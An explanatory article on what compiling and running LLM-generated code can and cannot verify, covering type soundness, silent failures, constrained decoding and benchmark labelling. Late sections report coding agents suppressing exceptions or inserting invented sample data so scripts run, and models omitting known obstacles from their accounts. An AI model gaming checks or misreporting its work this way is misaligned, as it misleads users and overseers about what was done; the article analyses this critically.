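# What compiling and running machine-generated code can and cannot verify

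## What a compile-and-run filter is and where it is used

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, can write a program from a description in plain English. They generate it a fragment at a time, like any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the program will work or do what the user asked. Developers therefore tend to screen the code automatically before it is used. The simplest screen is the compile-and-run filter, which keeps programs that compile and run without crashing, regardless of their output, and discards the rest.

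### The procedure

The first half of the filter, the compile check, examines only the program's text. A parser checks whether the text follows the language's grammar, with every bracket closed and every block properly indented. The compiler then matches each variable and function name to a definition. In typed languages such as C++, it also rejects operations on the wrong type of value, such as multiplying a word by a number. Python does much less of this in advance, so a misspelt variable name is usually detected only when the line containing it runs.

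The second half, the run check, runs the program on some input. The program runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do, because nobody has read the code yet and it might delete files. A time limit catches programs that never finish. When the program stops, the filter reads its exit status, a number that every process returns to the operating system. Zero means the program ended normally, and an uncaught error produces some other number. *ExecuGraph* (2026), a framework for generating server-side code, takes fairly typical precautions. It runs each program in a new Python process, with a default time limit of five seconds. The program cannot read the parent process's environment variables, which often contain access tokens, or use the built-in functions and modules that give access to the operating system or the network.

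A test suite also runs the program, but then it compares the output with an answer that somebody has supplied. People often call both procedures "execution filtering". *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu, 2025) describes the stricter one, which runs each candidate on a set of unit tests and keeps only the candidates that pass all of them. Another survey, *Mastering the Craft of Data Synthesis for CodeLLMs* (Chen, Arthur and colleagues, 2024), does not clearly separate the two. It describes pipelines that generate solutions and test cases, keep the samples that "run successfully", and retry the failures until the code executes. According to the survey, this ensures the accuracy of the dataset. If running successfully includes passing the tests, that claim depends on the quality of the tests. If it does not, the claim is wrong, because a program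 can run without error and still give the wrong answer.

### A wrong program that passes

Suppose the task is to return the median of a list of numbers, and for an even number of values the mean of the two middle ones. A model answers with this Python function:

```python
def median(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[len(xs)//2]
```

A function meant to return the median sorts the list, halves its length (rounding down) and returns the value at that position, counting from zero. On [3,1,2], the sorted list is [1,2,3], the position is 1, and the function correctly returns 2. On [1,2,3,4], the position is 2 and the function returns 3, but the median is 2.5. A compile-and-run filter keeps the function because it compiles and finishes in microseconds on both lists without warnings.

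The sentence that sets the task is a specification, a statement of what the program must do. A specification can be formal or, as here, in plain English, and a program is correct only relative to a specification. If the task had been to return the larger of the two middle values, as `median_high` in Python's standard library does, the same function would be correct on [1,2,3,4]. Under the actual specification, the function has a semantic error, meaning that it compiles but doesn't do what the specification requires. The run on [1,2,3,4] is a silent failure because it ends normally with a wrong result.

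Catching the error requires an oracle, which is any way of deciding whether an output is right for a given input. A person who works out 2.5 by hand is an oracle for that one list. Oracles are scarce in practice. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes the lack of automatic oracles as a general bottleneck for test automation, because without them a human has to judge the behaviour.

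A filter makes a false acceptance when it passes a wrong program, such as the median function. It makes a false rejection when it rejects a correct program, for example because the sandbox lacks a library the program needs. Two figures summarize a filter's performance over many programs. The gap is the share of programs that pass minus the share that are correct, in percentage points. The residual error rate is the share of accepted programs that are wrong.

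The same gap between the pass rate and the share of correct programs can occur with different residual error rates. If *P* is the share of the batch that passes, *C* the share that is correct, *a* the share falsely accepted and *r* the share falsely rejected, then *P* = (*C* − *r*) + *a*, because every program that passes is either correct or a false acceptance. The gap *P* − *C* therefore equals *a* − *r*, while the residual error rate is *a*/*P*. Suppose 90 of 100 programs pass and 60 are correct, a gap of 30 points. If all 60 correct programs pass, 30 of the 90 that pass are wrong, a residual error rate of 33%. If the sandbox wrongly rejects five correct programs, 35 of the 90 are wrong and the rate is 39%. A gap calculated from two published percentages can therefore understate how many incorrect programs passed.

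### Why people use it anyway

The filter's main appeal is that it needs no known correct answers. A new request from a user comes with no test suite, and neither do a million model-generated programming exercises. But every programming language comes with a compiler or an interpreter, and a crash is a bad sign in nearly any program. Testers call this kind of signal an implicit oracle. *The Test Oracle Problem*, a set of course notes, lists exceptions, abnormal termination and crashes as examples and states that the approach applies to almost all programs. The filter also takes only a few seconds of computer time per program and no human attention.

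The filter also removes code that really is broken. Ding, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), in *SEMCODER*, ran about 43,100 Python solutions from an earlier synthetic dataset and found that about 11,600 (26.9%) would not execute, although the model had been told to write correct and self-contained code. Only 1,178 of the failures were syntax or indentation errors, which a parser can catch. Another 6,191 came from a missing module, a failed import, a missing file, or a program waiting for keyboard input that never arrived. Some of those programs were surely broken, but others may have worked outside that sandbox, so the filter could wrongly reject them.

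### Choosing among candidates

One of the earlier uses of the idea with neural networks was in translating questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Wang, Tatwawadi and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Text-to-SQL Generation with Execution-Guided Decoding*, noticed that an unfinished SQL query can often already run. Their method keeps several partial queries as the model writes. When a partial query is executable, the method runs it against the table and drops it if the result is a parsing error, a runtime error or an empty table. In their example, a condition asking for an opponent "greater than" the name Haugar causes a runtime error, and one asking for the opponent UEFA finds no rows, so the method drops both before the model completes them.

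The filter raised the share of queries returning the right result from 78.4% to 83.8% for Wang and colleagues' best model on WikiSQL, a collection of some 80,000 questions about Wikipedia tables. That is a good improvement for a change that needed no retraining, though roughly one query in six was still wrong. The filter also rejects queries that return empty results, which goes beyond checking whether they run. Wang and colleagues state openly that this rule assumes every query must return something. If the true answer to a question is "none", the filter would wrongly reject a correct query.

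In *From Words to Code*, Khatry, Deep and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's Codex, a large language model, to generate 25 candidate programs per request in SQL, the Python library Pandas, or M, the formula language of Excel's Power Query. A filter called SemFilter ran each program on a sample of the user's data and removed any that threw an exception. On Spider, a standard SQL benchmark, an average of 8.4 of the 25 candidates passed. The top-ranked remaining program was correct 76.0% of the time, compared with 73.2% without the filter. The gain was much larger in M, where Codex was weaker. On one M benchmark, the filter raised accuracy from 19.7% to 39.5%.

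Khatry and colleagues give an example in which SemFilter keeps incorrect programs. A user wants to trim the last character from every entry in a column. The model's first choice calls a function with too few arguments and crashes, so SemFilter removes it. Two other candidates return *only* the last character of each entry, nearly the opposite of the request. Both run without error, so they stay in the list, ranked above the correct program. Khatry and colleagues knew about this problem, and most of their paper is about grouping the remaining programs by output and re-ranking them.

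They are less careful with their wording than with their method, and call a program "semantically valid" if it "completes without throwing an exception". The term has some precedent, since compiler writers use "semantic analysis" for checks on names and types, and Wang and colleagues had already used "semantic errors" for queries that crash or return nothing. But most readers will take a semantically valid program to be one that does the right thing. By this definition, the median function is semantically valid on [1,2,3,4], where it returns the wrong number. *PrivCode++* (2026) still uses similar wording, describing synthetic programs that fail its execution filter as failing "basic functional correctness". That is mostly fair, but it can lead readers to conclude wrongly that programs that pass the filter have basic functional correctness.

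Current SQL systems still run candidate queries, usually as one stage among several. In *SIRIUS-SQL*, Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026) sort each execution into clean, runtime error, timeout or empty, and repair each kind of failure differently. They then choose among the clean queries by comparing their results and having a language model judge them in pairs. In *Why, Where, How*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) prefer candidates that execute and return rows, but they say that execution alone does not establish correctness.

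### Screening training data

Developers also use models to write exercises and solutions for training other models, often producing too much code for people to read. In *Genetic Instruct*, Majumdar, Noroozi and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA expanded 512 seed questions into more than 7.5 million coding instructions, applying only the first part of the filter. They parsed each solution with Python's `ast` module and sent those that parsed to a language model judge, whether or not they could run. They called execution ideal but said they skipped it because of missing dependencies, language constraints, and solutions that belong inside a larger, unavailable codebase.

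To build PyX, the training set for their SemCoder model, Ding and colleagues executed every generated solution and kept those that ran. When one failed, they had the generating model debug it and try again until the code ran. They describe the Python interpreter as "low-cost supervision", but it only catches crashes. A median function that ran but returned the wrong answer would have passed this step as readily as a correct one.

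### Executability as a score

Some benchmarks report the filter's pass rate as a separate result, particularly for code that draws charts, where judging the picture takes a lot of effort. In *CodePercept* (2026), for example, the evaluator saves the code to a file, runs it in a clean sandbox, and counts a success if the exit code is 0 and the expected image file exists, so a blank image would pass.

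Reporting how often programs run is fine if the label is accurate. *CoDA* (2025), a system of agents for data visualisation, says that its Execution Pass Rate captures "basic syntactic and dependency reliability", and *VisCoder2* (2025) reports the same rate beside a separate score for whether the chart follows the instructions. Execution rates can be much higher than scores for correctness. In *Text2Vis* (2025), 87% of GPT-4o's programs ran, but 40% of its answers matched. *ManiBench* (2026), which tests code for mathematical animations, uses a worse label, "Executability (Pass@1)". Its score counts scripts that raised no exception and used no deprecated features, whereas pass@1 in the rest of the field means the share of problems for which a single attempt passes a test suite, so the two figures are not comparable.

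### Agents that edit until the error disappears

Coding agents use the filter as a stopping rule. *Do the Numbers Match the Plot?* (2026) describes a typical loop in a data-analysis agent: GPT-5.1 writes plotting code, the system runs it, and any error message goes back to the model for another attempt until the script succeeds or the retries run out. In *VisCoder* (2025), two rounds of self-correction raised GPT-4o's pass rate on tasks for the Python plotting library Matplotlib from 94.9% to 99.4%. But the loop also ends if the model deletes the offending line or wraps it in a handler that suppresses the exception, instead of repairing the code. The median function never triggers a retry because it produces no error message.

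*MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes a research assistant from Leipzig that executes the Python it writes, compiles its C++, and only parses and lints its R (linting is an automatic search for suspicious patterns in the text). The tool makes at most three repair attempts, stopping sooner if the same error recurs, and labels all the code it gives the user as executed, compiled or linted. Fischer and colleagues state that a clean run does not verify the result, since a script can still pick the wrong variable, apply the wrong formula or misread a unit, and that the user must make the final check. The tool therefore returns the figure along with the code, because a reader can spot an inverted trend in a figure more easily than a wrong number in text.

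## What a successful compile establishes

A compiler checks source code, then translates it into a form that a machine can execute. When programmers ask whether something compiles, they usually mean whether it passes the checks, and *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev et al., 2026) uses the word in that sense. The checks run in stages, and a program must pass all of them to compile.

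### What each stage rejects

Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, illustrate the stages with a half-written function in TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript. The function should decide whether a piece of text represents a whole number. It has already converted the text to a number named `num`, and the code so far ends in `parseInt(num`. Here are five ways to continue it:

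| Next characters | Outcome |
|---|---|
| `;` | The parser rejects this because the bracket is still open. |
| `ber` | The name becomes `number`, and the program defines no variable with that name. |
| `()` | The type checker rejects this because it calls `num` as a function, and `num` is a number. |
| `, 10)` | The type checker rejects this because `parseInt` takes text, and `num` is a number. |
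| `.toString()` | Every stage accepts this, because it turns `num` back into text. |

CodeLlama 34B, one of the models in the study, wrote the version with `, 10)`. Plain JavaScript has no type check and would have converted the number to text and continued running.

Rust adds a check on how programs use memory. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues describe a function that keeps a reference to a message's header, deletes the header from the message, and then tests whether the header began with "HIGH". The reference points into the message's memory, so after the deletion it would point to whatever text had moved up to fill the space. Rust's borrow checker rejects the function because it changes the message while the reference is still in use. The equivalent C++ code can compile and read the wrong characters. Copying the header before deleting it fixes the error, but the repaired function would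 still compile if it looked for the wrong word.

### Type soundness

Type checking has the most precise guarantee of these stages. In *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming*, Milner (1978) proved that a well-typed program in a small example language cannot fail at run time because of a type error. The slogan for this is that well-typed programs cannot "go wrong". In *A Syntactic Approach to Type Soundness*, Wright and Felleisen (1994) found a more flexible proof that treats running a program as rewriting it step by step. They extended the result to the core of Standard ML, including exceptions and variables that change value.

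The usual modern statement has two parts. In *Type Safety*, a chapter of Robert Harper's textbook on programming languages, they read as follows, where *e* : τ means that expression *e* has type τ, and *e* → *e*′ means that one step of evaluation turns *e* into *e*′:

- **Preservation:** if *e* : τ and *e* → *e*′, then *e*′ : τ.
- **Progress:** if *e* : τ, then either *e* is a finished value or there is some *e*′ such that *e* → *e*′.

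An expression is stuck if it is not a finished value and no evaluation rule applies to it, as when a program tries to add a number to a word. Progress means that a well-typed expression is not stuck, and preservation means that it is still well typed after each step. Applying the two in turn shows that a well-typed program never reaches an operation on values of the wrong type. Wright and Felleisen proved preservation, but instead of proving progress they analysed the stuck expressions and showed that none is well typed.

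A program can satisfy the theorem and still run forever, since there can always be another step. The theorem also covers only the errors that the types describe. In Harper's example, 3 divided by 0 is well typed because both operands are numbers, yet it has no result. A language designer can either strengthen the types to exclude zero divisors or make the program signal an error when it runs. Most choose the run-time error, because a compiler can rarely prove that a divisor is not zero without also rejecting many good programs.

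Practical languages often leave ways around the theorem. TypeScript has a type called `any` that switches off checking for a value, and C lets a programmer reinterpret one type of data as another. Type checkers also reject some programs that would run correctly. Milner describes a function that applies another function, such as list reversal, to each of two lists. His system rejects it when the lists hold different types of item, though the code would run without error. He still called ML's type checker "a valuable filter" that caught a significant proportion of programming errors.

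### The median function has the right type

Neither preservation nor progress mentions the task. Here is the faulty median function with type annotations:

```python
def median(xs: list[float]) -> float:
    return sorted(xs)[len(xs)//2]
```

The function's annotations specify a list of numbers as input and a number as output. A Python type checker such as mypy correctly accepts this because sorting a list of numbers gives a list of numbers, and picking one item gives a number. Functions that return the smallest value, the mean, or always zero have the same type. On [1,2,3,4], the wrong answer, 3, and the right answer, 2.5, are both numbers.

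Changing the function's signature does not reliably catch the faulty median. In Rust, if the function takes whole numbers and declares a floating-point result, the compiler rejects a direct translation of the faulty code because it returns an item from the list without converting it. But the obvious repair is to convert the item to floating point, after which the function compiles and returns 3.0. With a whole-number result declared instead, the faulty function would compile and a correct one that returned 2.5 would not.

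### The verdict depends on the language

Suppose the generated code calls a function, `sort_list`, that is not defined anywhere. Python still compiles the code to bytecode, the instructions its interpreter runs, because a program can define a function at any time before calling it. A test run also misses the error if its input never reaches the branch containing the call. Java's compiler would reject an equivalent program because it looks up every method name before the program runs.

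A C compiler checks many things before a program runs, but it also accepts programs whose behaviour the language standard leaves undefined. For example, it may accept, without a warning, a program that reads the eleventh item of a ten-item array. The standard places no requirements on what such a program does, so it may crash, return garbage or appear to work. A successful compile therefore rules out fewer errors in C than in Rust, and fewer still in Python.

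Compile rates are hard to compare between languages because some languages detect at compile time mistakes that others detect only at run time. In *CodeTransBenchmark* (2026), which tests models on translating programs between languages, Python translations have more run-time errors, and Go and Rust translations have more compile errors. Some of that difference comes from when each language detects mistakes, but some comes from real difficulty. In *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark of contest problems, models solve fewer problems in Rust, and the difference is larger for smaller models.

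### Putting more of the specification into types

Programmers can narrow what the compiler accepts by choosing more specific types. Separate types for metres and feet stop a program from adding the two by mistake. The median function currently crashes when given an empty list, and a type for non-empty lists would stop anyone from calling it with one.

Even ordinary types can catch logic errors. Mündler and colleagues describe a TypeScript function that DeepSeek Coder 33B wrote to find a number's largest divisor. Its loop returned a divisor when it found one, but for a negative input the loop never ran and the function returned nothing. The compiler rejected the function because its declared return type was a number. Forced to add another statement, the model wrote `return 1`, which is a sensible fallback, but the compiler would also have accepted `return 7`.

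Some languages have types detailed enough to require that a median function return the mean of the two middle values whenever the list has an even length. The faulty median function would then fail to compile, but a correct one would need a proof that it meets the requirement. Checking that proof is formal verification.

### Linters and static analysers

Linters look for suspicious patterns in code that may still compile, such as an unused variable or a comparison that is always true. Static analysers go further and work out, without running the program, which values could reach each line. They can warn about a possible out-of-range index or a file that the program never closes. They also raise false alarms, because they often have to allow for paths that the program can never take. *Programming Language Techniques for Bridging LLM Code Generation Semantic Gaps* (Du, Wang and Wang, 2025)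 describes excessive false positives as a frequent problem with conventional analysers.

Clippy, the standard Rust linter, has an optional rule against direct indexing. It would flag a Rust version of the median function, because indexing an empty list crashes the program. Fixing that defect would not change the function's answer for [1,2,3,4], which is 3 instead of 2.5. Neither the compiler nor the linter can catch this error, because neither has a definition of the median to compare the code with.

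The model that writes the cleanest code may not write the most correct code. In *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026), an evaluation of open models in several languages, Stable-Code-Instruct-3B had the best score for code structure and the worst for working programs. Qwen did well when its programs ran but passed the linters less often than several other models. A filter that selects programs by lint score could easily choose incorrect ones.

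### Compile errors in generated code

The largest study of these errors, *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026), collected 86,726 failing programs that seven models had written for 1,651 programming-contest problems. Of these, 52,669 did not compile, and 34,057 compiled but raised an error on at least one test. The study excluded programs that ran but gave wrong answers (silent failures), so its total is not an overall error rate. Rust accounted for 23,416 of the compile failures and Java for 6,996, although the models had attempted the same problems in each language.

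GPT-4.1-mini sorted the errors by cause. On a sample of 300 compile failures that people had also labelled, it matched their labels exactly between 84% and 91% of the time, depending on the language. With the standard prompt, the main causes made up these shares of each language's compile errors:

| Language | Missing import | Incompatible types | Undeclared variable | Ownership and lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
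| C | 35.5% | 21.9% | 10.4% | 0.0% |
| C++ | 56.6% | 20.3% | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| Java | 8.1% | 43.0% | 15.7% | 0.0% |
| Rust | 20.5% | 43.4% | 3.8% | 16.7% |

Many of these mistakes are trivial. C and C++ need an explicit import even to print a line, while Java loads its basic classes automatically. This explains much of the difference in missing imports between the languages. The mix of errors also depends on the model. Missing imports made up 93.2% of the C++ compile errors of Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, but GPT-oss:120b made that mistake only once.

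Mündler and colleagues report a much higher share for type errors, which made up 94% of the compile errors in their generated TypeScript. The other 6% were syntax errors. The two studies count differently, because Nogueira and colleagues put undeclared names, which TypeScript's type check also catches, in separate categories and dropped the general category for syntax errors. Both studies suggest that a parser alone, the check that Majumdar and colleagues applied to their training data, would miss most of the errors a full compiler catches.

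Fixing a compile error often still leaves the program wrong. Nogueira and colleagues also gave the models the error message and had them try again. They write that this feedback "reliably" resolves missing imports, and those errors did disappear in about 80% of cases, but the new program passed all its tests in only 12.4%. For undeclared variables, the error disappeared in 76% of cases and the program passed in 5.3%.

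Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026), in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, gave 16 models a C compiler and up to five attempts at each of 699 tasks. The share of programs that compiled rose by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points, depending on the model, but the programs' similarity to reference solutions hardly changed. Kjellberg and colleagues conclude that the compiler helped without altering what the programs meant. That conclusion is too strong, because programs that look alike can behave differently. Still, the similarity scores provide no evidence that the additional programs that compiled were closer to a right answer.

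Newer models still make both kinds of mistake. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.5 on programs for industrial controllers. In those tests, 8.65% of attempts failed to compile or build, and 12.39% ran but behaved wrongly.

### Forcing programs to compile

Type-constrained decoding, which Mündler and colleagues introduced, prevents type errors while the model is writing code. Each time the model proposes the next fragment of text, a checker determines whether the program, with that fragment added, could still become well-typed. If not, the method discards the fragment and the model proposes another. A program completed this way has no type errors, though a model can get stuck in a loop and run out of time before finishing.

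Mündler and colleagues tried this with six open-weight models on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises with tests. Compile errors fell by 75.3% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP across two tasks, writing new functions and translating functions from Python. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% for new functions and 5.0% for translations. These are relative increases, so the rise in percentage points was even smaller.

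The results for individual models show two reasons for the difference. Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, wrote 636 new functions for HumanEval, of which 103 failed to compile. The constraint cut that to 44, so 59 more programs compiled, but the pass rate rose only from 29.1% to 30.2%, or about seven programs. Most of the other newly compiling programs were still wrong. With Qwen2.5 32B, a stronger model, compile failures fell from 17 to 2 and the pass rate rose from 79.6% to 81.8%, or about 14 programs. Nearly all the newly compiling programs were correct, but with only 17 failures in 636, a perfect constraint could have added at most 2.7 points to the pass rate.

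These gains also depend on how Mündler and colleagues applied the method. Their checker handles only part of TypeScript, so they used it only on programs that had already failed to compile. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, applied the same checker to every program and found that models produced correct programs more often without the constraint in nearly every comparison. At the least random setting on HumanEval, the constraint raised CodeLlama 34B's compile rate from 92.6% to 94.9% but lowered its share of correct programs from 50.3% to 46.5%. Qwen2.5 32B got worse on both measures. Its compile rate fell from 98.1% to 90.9%, and its share of correct programs fell from 82.3% to 72.3%.

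Biagiola and colleagues trace the damage to false rejections, in which the checker forbids some valid code, such as a call to a function defined further down the file. The model then has to continue with text it would rarely write, and often produces rambling output until it runs out of time or space. In their tests with a syntax checker that accepted every valid program, constrained models outperformed unconstrained ones by 2.5% for a 32B model and by up to 54% for a 2B model.

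Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, a later team that overlaps with the first, use the ordinary Rust compiler instead of rewriting the type checker. Their system fills the gaps in a half-written program with placeholders, runs the compiler on the result, and shows the model any error message while the model is still writing. Compared with checking only the finished file, this reduced compile errors and produced more correct programs in most of the combinations of model and task they tried.

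## What a successful run establishes

Passing the run check shows only that the program finished once, on a particular input and in a particular environment, within the time limit and without an uncaught error. A compiler can't provide this evidence because it doesn't run the program. A run can expose a call to an undefined function such as `sort_list`, which Python's compiler accepts, provided execution reaches the call. In *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison argues that an invented function does little harm because the error message appears as soon as the code runs. He worries more about mistakes that produce no message, which he says happen all the time.

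A filter that relies on the exit status can miss errors, because a process can return zero after something inside it has failed. In Python, an uncaught exception in a background thread stops only that thread, and the main program can still exit with status zero. In a Unix shell, a pipeline normally returns the status of its last command, so `cat sales.txt | wc -l`, which counts the lines in a file, prints 0 and exits with status zero even if the file doesn't exist.

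A file that contains only the median function also passes, because Python stores the definition, reaches the end of the file and exits without sorting anything. To run the function, the filter has to call it on a list that somebody has chosen.

### Other inputs

The choice of list decides the verdict:

| Input | Result | Right answer | Run check |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[3, 1, 2]` | 2 | 2 | Pass |
| `[1, 2, 3, 4]` | 3 | 2.5 | Pass |
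| `["8", "9", "10"]` | "8" | 9, or an error | Pass |
| `[]` | `IndexError` | Not specified | Fail |

The function fails the check only on the empty list, and that crash is unrelated to its semantic error. The third row shows the result when a program reads numbers from a text file without converting them. Python sorts text alphabetically, so "10" comes first and "8" ends up in the middle. Type annotations would not prevent this, because Python ignores them when it runs the code.

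Willison advises never trusting code until you have seen it work. A developer who follows this advice and looks at the 3 may well notice that something is wrong, because the developer is acting as an oracle.

Some faults crash programs fairly reliably. In the contest programs that Nogueira and colleagues collected, out-of-bound accesses like the one on the empty list were the most common run-time error in every language, and made up as much as 59.9% of run-time errors in C++. Mistakes in reading the input reached 26.0% in Java and 22.4% in Rust. Out-of-bound and recursion errors became more frequent on harder problems. The C++ figure probably understates how often programs read outside an array, because C++ doesn't check most array accesses. A program that read a garbage value and kept running would usually have given a wrong answer, and the study excluded wrong answers.

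Running a program on ordinary inputs also shows little about what a hostile input could do. A program that builds a database query by pasting in a username works for Smith, but an attacker who types a fragment of SQL instead may be able to read the whole table. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 valid runs of seven coding-agent frameworks and confirmed 170 "silent failures", about one in six, in which a repair passed its tests but contained a vulnerability. Both of its datasets focus on security, so the rate may be lower for everyday code. The study recommends checking every file an agent produces, not just the one the agent set out to repair.

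### Other machines and other moments

Generated code often contains assumptions about the machine it runs on. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes patches that hard-code one machine's directory structure and fail on any system laid out differently. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a program that writes to `/tmp/output.txt` without checking that the directory exists. Linux has a `/tmp` directory, but Windows normally doesn't. Code can also depend on a particular library version. Pandas 2.0 removed a method for appending rows to a table, so a program that calls it runs under version 1.5 and crashes under 2.0.

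Undefined behaviour in C is another source of such differences. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) applied static analysis to model-written changes to open-source projects and found uninitialised variables, among other faults. The effects of uninitialised variables vary with the compiler and the machine. For example, if a programmer never sets a running total to zero, it may start at zero on one computer, because the memory happens to hold zeros, and at an arbitrary number on another.

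Programs that do several things at once can produce different results from run to run on the same machine. Suppose two threads each add 10 to a bank balance of 100 by reading the balance, adding 10 and writing the result back. If one finishes before the other starts, the balance is 120. If both read the balance before either writes, both write 110 and one deposit is lost, but the program still exits with status zero. The order depends on how the operating system schedules the threads, and the order that loses a deposit may occur only once in many thousands of runs.

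A program without threads can also give different results from one run to the next. Python changes how it hashes text each time it starts, which affects the order of items in a set. A program that takes the first name from a set of names may return Anna in one run and Ben in the next.

### Crashes that are not faults

The task for the median function doesn't specify what should happen with an empty list. Python's standard library function, `statistics.median`, is documented to raise a `StatisticsError` in this case, because an empty list has no median. A filter that ran programs on an empty list would reject this correct function and keep one that returned 0. The run check therefore favours programs that return a value anyway when an input has no right answer.

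A program can return a nonzero exit status even when it has worked correctly. As documented, the Unix search command `grep` returns 1 when it finds no matching line, and `diff` returns 1 when two files differ.

Many false rejections come from the sandbox, possibly including some of the import failures in Ding and colleagues' dataset. The review of code hallucinations lists missing dependencies and mismatched library versions among the causes of code that looks plausible but is unusable. A missing dependency is not always the model's error, though. A program that imports Pandas may work perfectly well for a user who has Pandas installed, even if it crashes in a sandbox without it. The program really is broken if the model invented the package it imports. Python raises the same `ModuleNotFoundError` in both cases, so a careful filtering process would rerun these programs in a better-equipped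 sandbox.

Time limits can also reject correct programs. A five-second limit rejects a program that needs ten seconds to process a large file, and it may reject one that takes four seconds on an idle machine if the machine is busy. A longer limit rejects fewer slow programs but makes the filter spend more time on each program that never finishes.

The input may also be invalid. A filter that generates inputs automatically may pass the median function a list that mixes numbers and words, which Python can't sort. The resulting `TypeError` is not evidence against the function, because the task was about lists of numbers. The filter can discard such errors only if someone has given it a description of the inputs the specification allows.

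### How failures become silent

It takes very little code to turn a crash into a silent failure. This version of the median function survives the empty list:

```python
def median(xs):
    try:
        return sorted(xs)[len(xs)//2]
    except IndexError:
        return 0
```

The function now passes the run check on all four inputs in the table, but it still returns 3 for [1,2,3,4], whose median is 2.5. If the list holds a day's temperatures and is empty because the sensor was switched off, the program reports a median of zero degrees, which is believable in winter.

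Programs also discard exceptions without putting anything in their place. A script meant to read 100 files that skips any that cause an error will exit normally even if it reads only 60. Skipping may be what the user wanted, but a user who sees only the final average can't tell that it leaves out 40 files.

A library's documented options can do the same damage by substituting default values. Pandas has a function that converts text to numbers, and one of its settings replaces anything it can't convert with a marker for missing data. Suppose a column of prices contains 800, 900 and "1,200". The comma prevents the last conversion, and Pandas skips missing values when it calculates a median, so the result is 850 instead of 900. In a longer column, this error would remove every price of a thousand or more that has a comma, without warning.

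Placeholder data is harder to spot because it can make the whole output look finished. If `sales.csv` is missing, a model can get the script to run by writing in a few rows of sample data. The chart then has a title and labelled axes, but the sales figures are invented. An agent that keeps editing until the error disappears can easily do this, and the user may have only the agent's own account of what it did.

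Those accounts are not always complete. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The system card's summary, discussed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, refers to "known obstacles", so the models had the information and left it out. Whether or not an agent also invents data, a user who isn't told about an obstacle has no reason to check.

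Silent failures can mislead the agent as well. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* describes an agent working on a bug in scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. The agent issued a malformed editing command that failed without an error message, so its fix was never applied and the tests kept failing. The agent treated those failures as evidence against the fix and switched to a worse one.

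### A repair that removed the symptom

In December 2025, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits described a more elaborate case in *Can chatbots craft correct code?*. The engineer had written Vendetect, a tool that finds code copied from one repository to another. A developer who suspected that somebody had stolen their code ran Vendetect, and it crashed with a stack trace, the list of function calls in progress when the error occurred.

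The developer asked Claude, Anthropic's model, for help. Claude blamed a recursive function (one that calls itself) and submitted a detailed bug report and a long patch that replaced the recursion with a loop. The diagnosis was plausible, because deep recursion can crash a Python program, and the engineer at first found it convincing. The patch stopped the crash, but Vendetect's output was now empty and its unit tests failed.

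The recursive function had been fine, since its inputs never made it call itself more than a few times. The developer's repository contained two files whose names differed only in capitalisation. The developer's macOS system treated such names as the same by default, and Git, the version-control program that Vendetect relies on, stops with an error when they collide. Vendetect had passed on Git's error correctly but buried the message under a stack trace. The engineer kept the original function and changed Vendetect to handle the collision and print a clearer message.

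A compile-and-run filter would have rejected the original, which was reporting a real problem with the input, and accepted the patch, which broke the tool. The patched version was also more dangerous to use because it failed silently. A developer looking for stolen code could easily read an empty result as evidence that nobody had copied anything.

### Turning silent failures into crashes

Programmers can make some silent failures detectable by having the program check itself. An assertion is a line that states a condition and stops the program if the condition is false. A runtime contract applies the same idea to a whole function, with preconditions that its inputs must meet and postconditions that its result must meet. For the median function, the obvious precondition is that the list is not empty. A reasonable postcondition is that at least half the values are no greater than the result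 and at least half are no smaller:

```python
def median(xs):
    assert len(xs) > 0
    m = sorted(xs)[len(xs)//2]
    assert sum(x <= m for x in xs) >= len(xs)/2
    assert sum(x >= m for x in xs) >= len(xs)/2
    return m
```

On [1,2,3,4], the median function still returns 3. The task asked for the mean of the two middle values, which is 2.5, but no assertion checks for that. The two assertions about the result check only that at least half the values are no greater than it and at least half are no smaller. Many textbooks define a median this way, and any number from 2 to 3 meets that definition, so both assertions pass even though 3 is the wrong answer for this task.

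A stricter condition would require as many values below the result as above it. That catches the error, since two values lie below 3 and only one above. But it also stops the program on [1,1,2], where the correct median, 1, has no values below it and one above. A badly chosen assertion can therefore reject correct results. Python also skips assertions when a user starts it with the optimisation option `-O`, so a check that works in the sandbox may not run in production.

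Sanitizers need less effort from the programmer. They are compiler options, mainly for C and C++, that add checks throughout a program. AddressSanitizer surrounds each array with a forbidden zone and checks memory accesses as they happen, so reading the eleventh item of a ten-item array stops the program with a report. It can miss an access that skips past the zone into another array. MemorySanitizer checks for decisions that depend on uninitialised memory. ThreadSanitizer checks for threads that use the same memory without coordinating, and can often detect the flaw in the bank example even in a run where the balance comes out at 120. All three slow the program, from about twofold for AddressSanitizer to fivefold or more for ThreadSanitizer, so developers mostly use them in testing.

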